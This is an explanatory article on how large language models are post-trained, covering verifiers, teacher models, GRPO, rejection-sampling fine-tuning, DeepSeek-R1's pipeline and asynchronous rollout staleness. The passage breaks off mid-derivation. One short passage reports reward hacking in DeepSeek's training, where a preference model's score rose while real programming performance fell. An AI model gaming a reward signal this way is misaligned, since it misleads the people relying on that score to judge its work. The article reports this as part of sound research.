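# Post-training loops that combine teacher models, verifiers and asynchronous rollouts

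## The parts of the loop and the update they feed

A large language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Developers first pre-train the model by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers inside it, until it predicts a very large body of existing text well. Post-training is any later adjustment of the weights meant to make the model useful for particular work, such as answering questions or repairing software. Much of post-training now runs as a loop in which the model attempts a task, another model or an automatic check evaluates the attempt, a training program adjusts the weights slightly in response, and the updated model attempts the next task.

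The judge in this loop has changed over the years. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, a lecture that accompanies the online textbook RLHF Book, starts with OpenAI's InstructGPT of March 2022, where the judge was a second model trained on human comparisons between answers. Checkable tasks such as mathematics became prominent with DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model of January 2025. In 2026 several developers trained a set of specialist models, then used them as teachers for a single final model.

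The loop's share of training has also grown. By Lambert's comparison, reinforcement learning, meaning training on scored attempts, used about 5% as much chip time as pre-training for DeepSeek-R1. For Reflection's Beam, released in October 2026, it used more than 1.7 times as much as pre-training, and for Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, released a month later, Lambert estimates about four times as much. These ratios overstate reinforcement learning's share of the arithmetic, because much of the chip time goes on generating text, which leaves the chips partly unused. Even so, developers who want to save money or time now look at this loop first.

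### Who writes and who judges

Most of the terms come from reinforcement learning, and the RLHF Book's *Lecture 3* explains how they apply to a language model. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, an action is the next token, and the policy is the model itself, which assigns a probability to each possible next token. The reward usually comes once, at the end. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, including any tool calls and their results. Beam's training used more than 100 million rollouts.

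The loop has four roles. Two of them are writing the tokens and judging them. The judge may be a verifier or a teacher. A verifier accepts, rejects or grades an output, and it can be an answer check, a test suite, a proof checker or a judging model. A teacher is a model whose outputs or token probabilities the policy is trained towards, and the policy is then called the student. Machines fill the other two roles. The sampler generates rollouts, and the learner updates the weights. (Much of the literature calls the sampler machines "actors".) Developers usually run the sampler and learner on separate groups of chips with separate software, because generating text one token at a time and computing weight changes over long finished texts are different computing jobs.

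In one arrangement, a strong teacher model writes solutions, a verifier discards the wrong ones, and the student learns to imitate the rest. In many 2026 systems, the student instead writes its own responses and the teacher scores them, which researchers call on-policy distillation.

An example from Helwig in *On-Policy Distillation (OPD)*, part of the documentation for the open-source training library verl, shows why it helps to let the student write. Suppose the student tends to prove things by algebra and the teacher by geometry. If the student only studies the teacher's proofs, it learns what the teacher would do halfway through a geometric argument. On its own, it will still start an algebraic one, which it hasn't been taught to continue. When the student writes, the teacher's advice applies to the algebraic proof the student has started.

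Scoring also takes little compute because the teacher doesn't have to generate a rollout. It reads the finished one and computes the probability it would have given each token at that position. In verl, the teacher's server generates only one token per rollout, which is discarded. The library requires the teacher and student to tokenize text the same way, so a typical pair comes from a single model family, such as a Qwen3 model with 32 billion weights teaching one with 8 billion.

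A verifier directly checks whether the task got done, but it may provide only a single bit of feedback for a rollout of fifty thousand tokens. A teacher provides feedback on every token, but this measures only how closely the student resembles the teacher. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (Zhang, 2026) describes several ways this can go wrong. The student may have followed a mistaken line of reasoning that the teacher would never have taken, where the teacher's probabilities are a poor guide, and closer token-by-token agreement can fail to improve final results at all. Many designs try to use both signals because neither is good enough to replace the other.

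### The update

In every arrangement, the learner receives tokens, each with a score for how desirable it was. A short piece of calculus called the policy gradient turns those scores into a change in the weights.

Take the smallest possible case, in which the policy chooses one token $a$ and the choice earns a reward $R(a)$. Write $\pi_\theta(a)$ for the probability of that token under weights $\theta$. The average reward is $J=\sum_a \pi_\theta(a)R(a)$, and its gradient, the direction in which to move the weights so that the average rises fastest, is

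$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_a R(a)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a)=\sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\,R(a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a).$$

The second step uses only the rule that the gradient of a quantity's logarithm is the quantity's gradient divided by the quantity. This makes the right-hand side an average over the policy's own choices, so the learner can estimate that average from tokens the policy sampled, without trying every token in the vocabulary.

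Longer texts add little difficulty. Lambert shows in the *Reinforcement Learning* chapter of the RLHF Book that the log-probability of a rollout is a sum with one term for each token the policy wrote, plus terms for what the environment did. The environment's terms do not depend on the policy's weights, so they vanish from the gradient. A learner can therefore train on rollouts full of web searches and program runs without modeling the web or the programs. It only has to mask out the tokens that the policy did not write.

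Two refinements give the form that nearly all current systems share. One replaces the raw reward with an advantage $A_t$, a number that says how strongly to make token $a_t$ more likely (positive) or less likely (negative). The other allows for the possibility that a slightly different version of the model wrote the text. With $s_t$ for the text before the token and $\mu$ for the probability that the sampler recorded when it chose the token, the update is

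$$\Delta\theta\;\propto\;\text{average over sampled tokens of}\;\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t\mid s_t)}\times A_t\times\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\right].$$

The last factor, the direction, is a list with one entry for every weight in the model. Each entry is the rate at which the token's log-probability would rise if that weight increased. Moving the weights along this list makes the token more likely in that context, and moving them the opposite way makes it less likely. Because probabilities must add up to one, changing one token's probability also changes the others. *Hybrid Policy Distillation for LLMs* (2026) points out that when an update lowers a token's probability, the freed probability goes to the remaining tokens in proportion to what they already had. The learner has information that one token was bad, but none about which token would have been good.

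The first factor is the importance weight, which is the current policy's probability for a token divided by the probability the sampler gave it when writing it. If the sampler gave a token 0.25 and the current policy, after the learner's updates, gives it 0.20, the weight is 0.20/0.25 = 0.8. Such tokens appear in the sample more often than the current policy would produce them, and multiplying by 0.8 corrects for the surplus. An average over one distribution exactly equals an average over samples from another if each sample is weighted by the ratio of the two probabilities. Applying the ratio token by token is only an approximation, because the earlier part of the text also came from the old policy. The complete correction would multiply the ratios of all the tokens, but over long rollouts that product becomes too unstable to use as it stands.

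The middle factor can be an advantage instead of a reward because subtracting a fixed baseline from the reward leaves the average update unchanged, as long as the baseline doesn't depend on which token the policy chose. The gradients of the log-probabilities, averaged over the policy's own choices, sum to the gradient of 1, which is zero, so a baseline that multiplies them all equally contributes nothing on average. The baseline does change the noise in the update. If every answer to an easy question earns a reward of 1, an update without a baseline pushes hard in favour of each answer without teaching the policy anything useful. Subtracting the average reward removes these pushes.

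Imitation fits the same formula. *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (Lv, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) writes the gradients of many training methods as a product of four parts: a mask that switches off unsafe updates, a probability in the denominator, an advantage, and the gradient of the policy's probability. Since the gradient of a probability is the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, this product is the update above with a mask in front. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model copies worked examples, is the case where the ratio and the advantage are both 1 for every token and the model didn't write the text. The paper uses this view to build a method that switches between imitation and reinforcement learning according to how often the model's own attempts succeed. On a 7-billion-weight mathematics model, the method beat the paper's strongest baseline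 by 7 points on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition.

That result is good evidence for mixing the two kinds of training, but weaker evidence that they are fundamentally the same. Lv and colleagues concede that treating a fixed set of examples this way assumes the examples cover the possible texts more fully than any real dataset does. The shared formula is most useful for comparing methods, because it shows that many methods with different names differ mainly in what they use for $A_t$ and where the text came from.

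### Two ways to fill in the advantage

With a verifier as judge, the commonest recipe is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in its DeepSeekMath work. The sampler writes several rollouts for one prompt, say $G$ of them, and the verifier gives each a reward $r_i$. The advantage of rollout $i$ is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

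If four rollouts earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5. Lambert's *Lecture 4* divides by $G$ when defining the standard deviation, which is then also 0.5, so the two successes get an advantage of +1 and the two failures get −1. (Code that divides by $G-1$, the default in PyTorch, gives ±0.87 instead. The difference matters little, but it has puzzled people who tried to reproduce the numbers by hand.) Every token in a rollout then receives that rollout's advantage, so a good step in a failed proof gets the same −1 as the mistake that made the proof fail. Only the comparison of many rollouts gradually distinguishes the good steps from the mistakes.

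Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare outcomes more weight. If one rollout in four succeeds, its advantage is about +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. Lambert reports a dispute over whether this is desirable. Some researchers proposed dropping the division because it favours questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. But a lone success on a hard question may be the most instructive rollout in the batch, and dropping the division gives it less weight. When all the rewards in a group are equal, the advantages are all zero and the group contributes nothing.

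When a teacher acts as judge, the advantage can come from the teacher log-ratio, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability for the token to the student's. In the earlier example, the current policy gives the token a probability of 0.20. If the teacher gives it 0.40, the log-ratio is ln(0.40/0.20), about 0.69, and because this is positive, the update makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it 0.10, the log-ratio is about −0.69 and the update makes the token less likely. The ratio should use the student's current probability rather than the 0.25 that the sampler recorded, which would give 0.47 in the first case. Zhang notes that the two choices are different estimators with different errors.

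The log-ratio is more than a plausible score. It belongs to a standard measure of the distance between two distributions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, which comes in two directions. With $q$ for the teacher's distribution over the next token and $\pi$ for the student's, the sums running over the whole vocabulary,

$$\text{forward KL}=\sum_v q(v)\log\frac{q(v)}{\pi(v)},\qquad \text{reverse KL}=\sum_v \pi(v)\log\frac{\pi(v)}{q(v)}.$$

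Forward KL weights each disagreement by the teacher's probability, and reverse KL by the student's. Both are zero when the two distributions match, and they differ most on tokens where teacher and student disagree badly. If the teacher gives a token probability 0.30 and the student gives it 0.001, that token adds about 1.71 to the forward KL and next to nothing to the reverse KL. If the probabilities are swapped, so are the contributions. Training on forward KL therefore pushes the student to keep some probability on every continuation that is likely under the teacher. Reverse KL instead pushes it to stop producing continuations that are unlikely under the teacher, so the student may settle on one of the teacher's several good continuations and give the rest little probability.

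Reverse KL is minus the log-ratio averaged over the student's choices, so it suits a student that writes its own text. If the vocabulary held only our token and one alternative, the student's probabilities would be 0.20 and 0.80 and the teacher's 0.40 and 0.60. The average log-ratio would then be 0.20 × 0.69 + 0.80 × (−0.29), or about −0.09, and the reverse KL would be about 0.09. Zhang shows that using a single sampled token's log-ratio as its advantage gives, on average, exactly the direction that lowers the reverse KL at that point in the text. This direction is not quite right for the whole rollout, because it leaves out how the current token affects later agreement between teacher and student.

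The learner can also skip the sampling and differentiate a KL directly over all the tokens the teacher might have preferred. The student then learns which tokens should replace a bad one. This requires moving far more data, because the teacher must supply a distribution at every position instead of one number. Helwig describes a compromise for forward KL that keeps only the teacher's most likely tokens, 32 by default.

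After we multiply by the importance weight of 0.8, the teacher's push on our token is about 0.55. The verifier's push is 0.8 if the token is in one of the two successful rollouts and −0.8 if it is in a failed one, where it opposes the teacher's. Some systems, including Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, add the two signals into one advantage, so the larger signal determines the direction of the update.

### Waiting for the slowest rollout

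The importance weight would hardly matter if the policy that generated the text were always the policy being trained. Synchronous training keeps them the same by making the sampler and the learner take turns. The sampler finishes a batch, the learner updates the weights, and the sampler starts again with the new weights. This is inefficient, especially for reasoning models, because their answers run from ten thousand tokens to more than a hundred thousand, and one slow answer can leave most of the chips idle.

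Suppose a sampler can run eight rollouts at once. Seven of the first eight take two minutes and the other takes ten. Every later rollout takes two minutes, and each update takes one minute. In the asynchronous version, generation and training overlap. A free slot immediately starts a new rollout with the newest weights, and the learner begins an update whenever it has seven finished rollouts.

| Minute | Synchronous | Asynchronous |
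|---|---|---|
| 0 | Eight rollouts start under version 0 | Eight rollouts start under version 0 |
| 2 | Seven finish and their slots fall idle | Seven finish, seven new ones start, and the first update begins |
| 3 | Waiting | Version 1 is ready |
| 4 to 9 | Waiting | Three more sets of seven finish, and versions 2, 3 and 4 follow |
| 10 | The long rollout finishes and the first update begins | The long rollout finishes while version 4 is current |
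| 11 | Version 1 is ready, after 8 rollouts | Version 5 is ready, after 35 rollouts |

In the synchronous column, the eight slots are busy for 24 of the 88 available slot-minutes. In the asynchronous column, all eight stay busy, but the learner trains on rollouts from older versions of the weights. A rollout's staleness is the number of updates between the version that generated it and the version being trained on it. The long rollout reaches the learner at minute 10, and the weights have been updated four times since it began, so its staleness is 4. Most of the short rollouts have a staleness of 1.

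*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates the age a rollout gains during generation from the age it gains while it waits, finished, for the learner. The long rollout in the table gained all of its age during generation. But eight rollouts are ready at minute 10 and the learner takes only seven, so if it takes the long one, a short one stays behind and is a version older by the time the learner takes it. Faster generation would help with the first kind of age, and managing the queue would help with the second.

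Training is on-policy when the current policy wrote the text it learns from, and off-policy when an older version or another model wrote it. *Unlocking Stable On-Policy RL on TPU with Bitwise-Zero Train–Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a post by Google engineers, uses a strict definition, under which the same policy must both generate and evaluate every token in the update. Even the synchronous column can fail to meet this definition, because the sampler and the learner run different code and can compute slightly different probabilities for the same token with identical weights. The name "on-policy distillation" follows a looser usage, under which text from a recent version of the student still counts. Most practitioners accept this, and Lambert describes current systems as resting on a presumption that nearly on-policy data is good enough. Experiments have to determine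 how far from on-policy the data can be.

### Four questions for any loop

One update rule covers a great many systems, so the rule by itself doesn't tell them apart. Four questions do most of that work.

Either the teacher or the student can write the training tokens. If the teacher writes them, the student trains on good solutions from the start, including solutions it could never have found. If the student writes them, it trains on the situations its own outputs lead to, but the verifier has nothing to reward if the student never produces a correct answer.

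A proof checker, a panel of specialist teachers and a copy of the student that is given the answer will each lead to a different weight update, even when they judge the same rollout.

The judgement may come for each token, for each turn (one stretch of the model's writing between tool results), or once for the whole rollout. Developers have switched between these options within a product line. According to Zhang, the developers of GLM-5.2 stopped comparing whole rollouts within a group when their tasks grew long, and returned to an older method in which an additional model estimates an advantage for every token.

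*Zero Mismatch, Simple Async RL* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports training on mathematics with rollouts 2 and 8 updates old, and on tool-use tasks with rollouts 64 updates old, meaning the model had been updated 64 times since those rollouts were generated.

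## DeepSeek-R1: imitating the solutions that pass a check

In the simplest version of the loop, the policy imitates whole solutions that a verifier has accepted. This doesn't require negative scores or a teacher's probabilities.

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used this loop to train a model on its own solutions. The researchers started with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, and questions that had answers but no worked solutions. They prompted the model with a few example solutions, often ten, and had it write reasoning and an answer for each question. They kept the reasoning that ended in the right answer, fine-tuned the original GPT-J on it, and had the fine-tuned model attempt the questions again, repeating these steps until accuracy stopped rising. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the final model scored 72.5%, against 73.0% for a fine-tuned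 model 30 times its size.

The general method is called rejection-sampling fine-tuning. The paper usually cited for it is *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2023), which adds varied sampled solutions to the training set.

### A filter is an advantage of 1 or 0

Zelikman and colleagues showed that their filter approximates a policy gradient. Let $R_i$ be 1 if the verifier accepts solution $y_i$ to problem $x_i$, and 0 if it doesn't. Then

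$$\Delta\theta\;\propto\;\sum_i R_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i).$$

This is the general update with the importance weight fixed at 1 and the raw reward used as the advantage. For the earlier group of four rollouts with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 1, GRPO gives advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1, while the filter gives 1, 0, 0 and 1.

When a policy learns from text it has just generated, subtracting a constant baseline doesn't change the average update. Giving accepted attempts an advantage of 1 and rejected ones 0 therefore pushes the policy in the same average direction as 0.5 and −0.5, usually with more noise. This equivalence fails in STaR, which takes many steps on each batch, and in distillation, where another model wrote the text. In both cases, the student learns nothing from the rejected attempts.

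The filter also changes the mix of problems. Suppose a model writes 16 solutions to each problem and the developers keep every correct one. A problem it solves 15 times supplies 15 training examples, a problem it solves once supplies one, and a problem it never solves disappears. If $Z(x)$ is the share of attempts at problem $x$ that pass, the update becomes

$$\Delta\theta\;\propto\;\sum_x Z(x)\times\text{average over accepted solutions to }x\text{ of}\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x),$$

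which gives easy problems the most weight. Developers can cap the number of solutions per problem, but a cap can't bring back the unsolved ones.

When the model couldn't solve a problem, STaR used "rationalization". The researchers gave the model the correct answer, asked for reasoning that led to it, and removed the hint before training. This often helped GPT-J, but it may harm stronger models. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) kept the model, problems and correctness filter the same and changed only whether the model wrote its reasoning towards a known answer. Training a strong reasoning model on its own answer-guided text sharply lowered its accuracy. Telling the model to reach the answer did more damage than showing it the answer. The reasoning tended to state the answer early and justify it backwards, which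 an answer check can't detect because the final answer is correct.

*Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) describes a milder remedy, which adds a hint only after an unaided attempt has stopped making progress. The demonstrating model could solve just 768 of the problems alone, so ordinary filtering could provide no more examples. The hints also have a drawback, as students that saw more of them in training wrote more hints to themselves and repeated themselves more when tested.

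### How DeepSeek used the filter twice

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, Nature, 2025) describes R1's training. A longer technical report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), details the data and the distillation experiments. DeepSeek alternated between imitation and reinforcement learning, and each round of imitation used filtered text from an earlier model.

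| Model | How DeepSeek trained it | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on the pre-trained model | 77.9 | 24.7 |
| Dev1 | The pre-trained model imitates a few thousand cleaned-up solutions | 59.0 | 50.1 |
| Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on Dev1 | 74.0 | 55.8 |
| Dev3 | The pre-trained model imitates about 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning on Dev3, with added rewards for helpfulness and safety | 79.8 | 87.6 |

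In AlpacaEval, a judging model compares answers to everyday requests.

The pre-trained model was DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion of them for each token. To make R1-Zero, DeepSeek trained it with GRPO for 10,400 updates, rewarding only correct answers and the required format. Even this training was partly off-policy, because the sampler generated 8,192 rollouts at a time and the learner split them into 16 batches, so the last batch had a staleness of 15 updates. The model's AIME accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its text was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English.

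For the first round of imitation, DeepSeek sampled multiple R1-Zero solutions to each of several thousand problems. It kept those with a correct answer and a readable format, and had DeepSeek-V3 tidy the text. The model trained on this set, Dev1, followed instructions much better than R1-Zero but scored 19 points lower on AIME, which DeepSeek attributes to the small size of the set. Reinforcement learning then recovered most of the loss. During this stage, DeepSeek also rewarded the model for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered performance but made the reasoning easier to read.

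The second round of imitation was far larger. DeepSeek sampled several solutions per problem from Dev2 and kept only the correct ones. Rules could check some solutions. For others, DeepSeek-V3 received the question, a reference answer and the new answer, and labelled the new answer "correct" or "incorrect". DeepSeek also removed reasoning that mixed languages or contained code blocks or long paragraphs.

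The final set had 804,745 examples: 395,285 in mathematics, 211,129 in code, 10,124 in science and engineering, 10,395 in logic and 177,812 in general tasks such as writing and translation. The examples averaged 5,355 tokens, for a total of about 4.3 billion. Mathematics and code made up three-quarters of the examples but about 92% of the tokens, because their solutions are long. The general examples did not pass through the same answer filter. DeepSeek reused part of DeepSeek-V3's training data for them, and human annotators checked the reasoning a model had added.

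As in STaR, the developers went back to the original pre-trained model and trained it on the new set to produce Dev3. Dev3 scored 4 points higher on AIME than Dev2, which had written the reasoning. Imitating only the accepted part of a model's output can therefore produce a better model, but Dev3 also learned from the general examples, so the filter may not account for the whole gain.

The last stage ran for 1,700 updates and used preference-based rewards only in the final 400. DeepSeek had found that training longer on these rewards led to reward hacking, in which the preference model's score kept rising while performance on programming contests fell.

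### Distilling into a smaller model

DeepSeek used the same 800,000 or so examples to fine-tune six smaller open models, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. It also tested the alternative on one of them. It ran more than 10,000 updates of reinforcement learning directly on Qwen2.5-32B, a pre-trained model with 32 billion weights, using mathematics, code and science problems. *DeepSeek-R1* gives these scores, in per cent:

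| Test | Reinforcement learning on the 32B model | Imitation of the filtered examples |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| MATH-500 | 91.6 | 94.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 |

Imitation beat reinforcement learning on every test, and on AIME the small student came within 1.4 points of Dev2, the checkpoint that had written the reasoning. But the student also benefited from reinforcement learning on a model about twenty times its size. DeepSeek used 101,000 GPU-hours to train R1-Zero, 41,000 to train R1 and 5,000 to create the fine-tuning data. The experiment is good evidence that imitation takes less compute once a strong teacher exists, but it doesn't compare the two methods at equal total compute.

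Other developers overtook these scores within months, at first mainly through better data. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments on how to build such training sets. Their OpenThinker2-32B matched DeepSeek's distilled 32B model on standard tests. Their later OpenThinker3-7B scored 69.0% on AIME 2024, close to the distilled 32B model, which has over four times as many weights. The best teacher they found was QwQ-32B, even though it scored lower than R1 on average.

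Reinforcement learning can also follow imitation. In the same comparison, DeepSeek's distilled 7B model scored 51.3% on AIME 2024, and AceReason, which is that model trained further with reinforcement learning, scored 71.0%.

### Exposure bias

The student that had studied only geometric proofs but started an algebraic one suffers from exposure bias, where errors tend to build up when a student trained on a teacher's text has to continue its own. Lambert explains this in *Lecture 7* with a result from imitation learning, the study of agents that copy an expert.

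Suppose the student makes a mistake with probability $\epsilon$ at each step as long as it is in situations the teacher would reach. If it can recover from a mistake, a text of $L$ steps has about $\epsilon L$ errors. In the worst case it never recovers, and a mistake at step $t$ spoils all the remaining $L-t$ steps. Adding these up gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{L}\epsilon\,(L-t)\;\approx\;\frac{\epsilon L^2}{2}.$$

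With an error rate of one in a thousand, a student that doesn't recover from its errors takes about 5 bad steps in 100 on average, compared with 0.1 for a student that does. Doubling the number of steps quadruples the first figure and doubles the second.

Lambert treats this as an analogy, since a language model's choices are rarely simply right or wrong. The worst case is also too pessimistic for reasoning models. R1-Zero's use of words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" rose five- to sevenfold during training, and accepted solutions can contain wrong turns that the model that wrote them later corrected. A student trained to imitate these solutions gets some examples of recovering from mistakes, but its own mistakes may be different, especially if it is much smaller than the model it imitates.

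In STaR, the gap between the training text and what the student would write itself starts small because the text comes from the student's own model family. DeepSeek's Qwen students instead learned from text written by DeepSeek-R1, which belongs to a different family. On-policy distillation addresses this gap directly, and the discussion of MiMo-V2-Flash below includes a measured gain.

Developers can also include more failures in the training text. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (Deng, Tong et al., 2026) joined some of the teacher's wrong attempts with a reflection prompt, followed by a correct solution. This method consistently beat ordinary rejection-sampling fine-tuning on mathematics, particularly on hard problems. It makes use of rejected attempts but doesn't remove exposure bias, because the failures are still the teacher's, not the student's.

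### How much the filter matters

Guha and colleagues tested whether training a student model on correct solutions helps. For each subject, they generated 63,200 answers, applied a filter, and fine-tuned a 7B model on 31,600 of the answers that passed. They also trained on all 63,200 and on a random half. The scores below are averages over eight tests in mathematics, code and science, with standard errors of about half a point.

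| Training set | Mathematics answers | Code answers |
|---|---|---|
| All 63,200, no filter | 41.9 | 42.2 |
| Random half | 41.6 | 39.8 |
| Answers that agree with the majority | 41.0 | 41.3 |
| Answers that a GPT model verified | 40.0 | 40.7 |
| Answers that a trained text classifier selected | 40.7 | 42.3 |

They concluded that filtering wasn't worth the lost data and left it out of their final recipe. The result is fairly convincing for mathematics, where a random half of the data did better than any filtered set. It is weaker for code, because the unfiltered set had twice as many examples as the filtered ones, and most filters beat a random half of equal size. None of the filters ran a program against a test suite or used a reference answer, so the experiment doesn't directly test the filter that DeepSeek used.

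In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a 4B model write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 mathematics problems, checked the answers, and trained separate students on the 22,222 correct solutions and the 25,778 wrong ones. On mathematics tests, the students trained on wrong solutions reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on correct solutions, and 94.7% of their gain from training. Their accuracy rose even on the problems whose wrong solutions they had trained on. For one 4B student, the rise was 21.5 points, compared with 23.3 with correct solutions. Yu and colleagues conclude that the student mainly learns how to work through a problem at length, which a solution with an arithmetic slip can still demonstrate.

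Wrong solutions were most useful when correct ones were scarce. With only 512 correct examples, adding five wrong ones for each raised average accuracy from 20.4% to 26.4%. *Hint Tuning* (2026) also scored higher on AIME 2025 when it trained on all 1,000 collected solutions (50.0%) than when it trained on only the 421 correct ones (43.3%). The larger set may account for some of the gain. Filtering out the wrong solutions had also removed many of the long attempts at hard problems.

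For code, by contrast, *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025) compared training on passing and failing solutions to the same problems, and the passing solutions produced models that were 3 points better. Yet earlier results in the same paper suggested that accepting only programs that pass every test can hurt, because it throws out useful solutions.

These results are consistent if filtering helps by picking better solutions to a given problem but hurts by shifting the training set towards easy problems. Yu and colleagues did not match the problems in their two sets, and their wrong solutions probably came more often from hard problems, which may have made up for the errors. Differences between mathematics and code could also explain the results. A mathematics experiment with matched problems would help to separate the two explanations. Until then, the evidence supports keeping a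 check where it is reliable and easy to run, but not discarding most of a small dataset because it fails the check.

A solution can pass even a strict filter and still be flawed. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) notes that rule-based checkers can reject equivalent answers and that superficial cues can sway judging models. *EpiCaR* (2026) reports that STaR-style training often harms calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. An answer check also tests only a solution's final result, so it can let through bad reasoning or hidden traits of the teacher. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) examined a medical model before and after distillation. On 784 questions that both versions answered correctly, the share of reasoning steps judged wrong rose from 22.1% to 37.5%.

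## AReaL to REINFORCE Zero: learning from a verifier with late rollouts

During R1's reinforcement learning, DeepSeek alternated between generating rollouts and updating the model. Training runs have since grown so large that few developers want to pay for chips that sit idle waiting for slow rollouts. Reflection trained Beam on about 10,500 Nvidia GB300 chips for four weeks, or roughly 7.1 million GPU-hours by Lambert's count. The run generated 100 million rollouts, an average of more than 40 per second. If slow rollouts had left a quarter of the chips idle, Reflection would have wasted about 1.8 million GPU-hours. That is over twelve times what DeepSeek used for all of R1's reinforcement learning, though DeepSeek's chips were older and slower.

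Other developers work at a similar scale. MiniMax's *Forge V2.0* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on a model with 3 trillion weights, across a cluster of 10,000 accelerators. Lambert also cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training rose from 5% of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined computing in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026, while pre-training fell from 67% to 7%.

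Asynchronous training gives two to three times the throughput of synchronous training, according to *Is Frontier Asynchronous RL Solved?*, a survey of developers that release their models' weights. Nearly all the leading developers in this group now train asynchronously. When a verifier is the only source of reward, asynchronous training means the learner has to improve the current policy using rewards that an older version earned.

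### AReaL's two reference policies

AReaL, a training system from Tsinghua University and Ant Group released in 2025, changed a common safeguard that behaves badly when rollouts arrive late. The safeguard comes from Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO, the older method that GRPO simplifies. PPO takes the ratio $r$ of the current policy's probability for a token to the old policy's, and gives the token this term in the quantity to be maximized:

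$$\min\big(r\,A,\;\text{clip}(r,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big).$$

The clip function replaces a value outside the range with the nearest endpoint, and $\epsilon$ is often about 0.2. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, once a token with a positive advantage has become 20% more likely, raising its probability further doesn't increase the objective, so its gradient is zero. The same happens to a token with a negative advantage once it has become 20% less likely. This limits how far a single batch can move the policy.

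The ratio corrects for the text having been sampled from another policy, and it also measures how far the update has moved the policy. With fresh rollouts, the same old policy can be used for both purposes. But suppose the sampler gave a token a probability of 0.20, and the policy has already raised it to 0.30 by the time the rollout reaches the learner. The ratio is then 1.5, which is above the limit of 1.2, so if the rollout was successful, the token contributes nothing to the update, even though this batch hasn't yet moved the policy.

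AReaL uses a different policy for each job. The sampling policy $\mu$ corrects for the origin of the text. A recent policy $\pi_{\text{prox}}$, taken when the learner starts on the batch, anchors the update:

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{prox}}}{\mu}\,\min\big(u\,A,\;\text{clip}(u,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big),\qquad u=\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{prox}}}.$$

In the example, $u$ starts at 1, so the token keeps its gradient, with a weight of 0.30/0.20 = 1.5. Clipping begins only when the token's probability reaches 0.36. With this change, allowing rollouts up to 8 updates old lowered AReaL's accuracy by about one point.

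### New weights in the middle of a rollout

PipelineRL, which Piché and colleagues published the same year, makes the rollouts themselves less stale. When the learner finishes an update, the sampler pauses briefly, loads the new weights and resumes the half-written text. In an example from the AI Engineer conference series, a response starts under one version of the policy and continues under the next two.

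In the earlier timetable, the ten-minute rollout reached the learner with a staleness of 4. If the sampler had loaded each new version as it became ready, the first three minutes of text would still have had a staleness of 4, but the last minute would have had a staleness of 0. At a steady generation speed, the average over all tokens would be 2.4. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* uses this average to define the staleness of a rollout generated by several versions. The sampler has to record each token's probability under the version that generated it, so that the importance weights have the right denominators.

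Many developers also limit the age of the rollouts they train on. *Is Anybody Doing Async RL Correctly?* reports that GLM-5's developers discard rollouts that exceed a staleness limit, while MiniMax uses a first-in, first-out queue. AReaL limits how far the sampler can run ahead of the learner.

*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* gives some evidence for strict limits. In its experiments on Qwen3-8B, looser limits slowed learning over the first 400 updates, most clearly at a limit of 8. But a strict limit makes the machines wait again, particularly on long tasks. Discarding rollouts by age also changes the mix of problems the model trains on, because harder problems tend to produce longer rollouts, which are older when they finish.

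The same paper therefore proposes PACE, which discards rollouts only when too many are waiting, and ranks them by

$$K_{\text{wait}}+F\times K_{\text{gen}}.$$

Here $K_{\text{wait}}$ is the age a rollout gained in the queue, and $K_{\text{gen}}$ is the age it gained during generation. $F$ lies between 0 and 1 and is small when the updated policy assigns the text about the same probabilities as before. A long rollout that the policy would still be likely to generate is therefore kept. On mathematics, PACE matched synchronous training with 47% less GPU time.

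### Why the exact correction is so noisy

Even a strict limit leaves some staleness to correct. The exact correction, as noted earlier, is the product of a rollout's token ratios,

$$w=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

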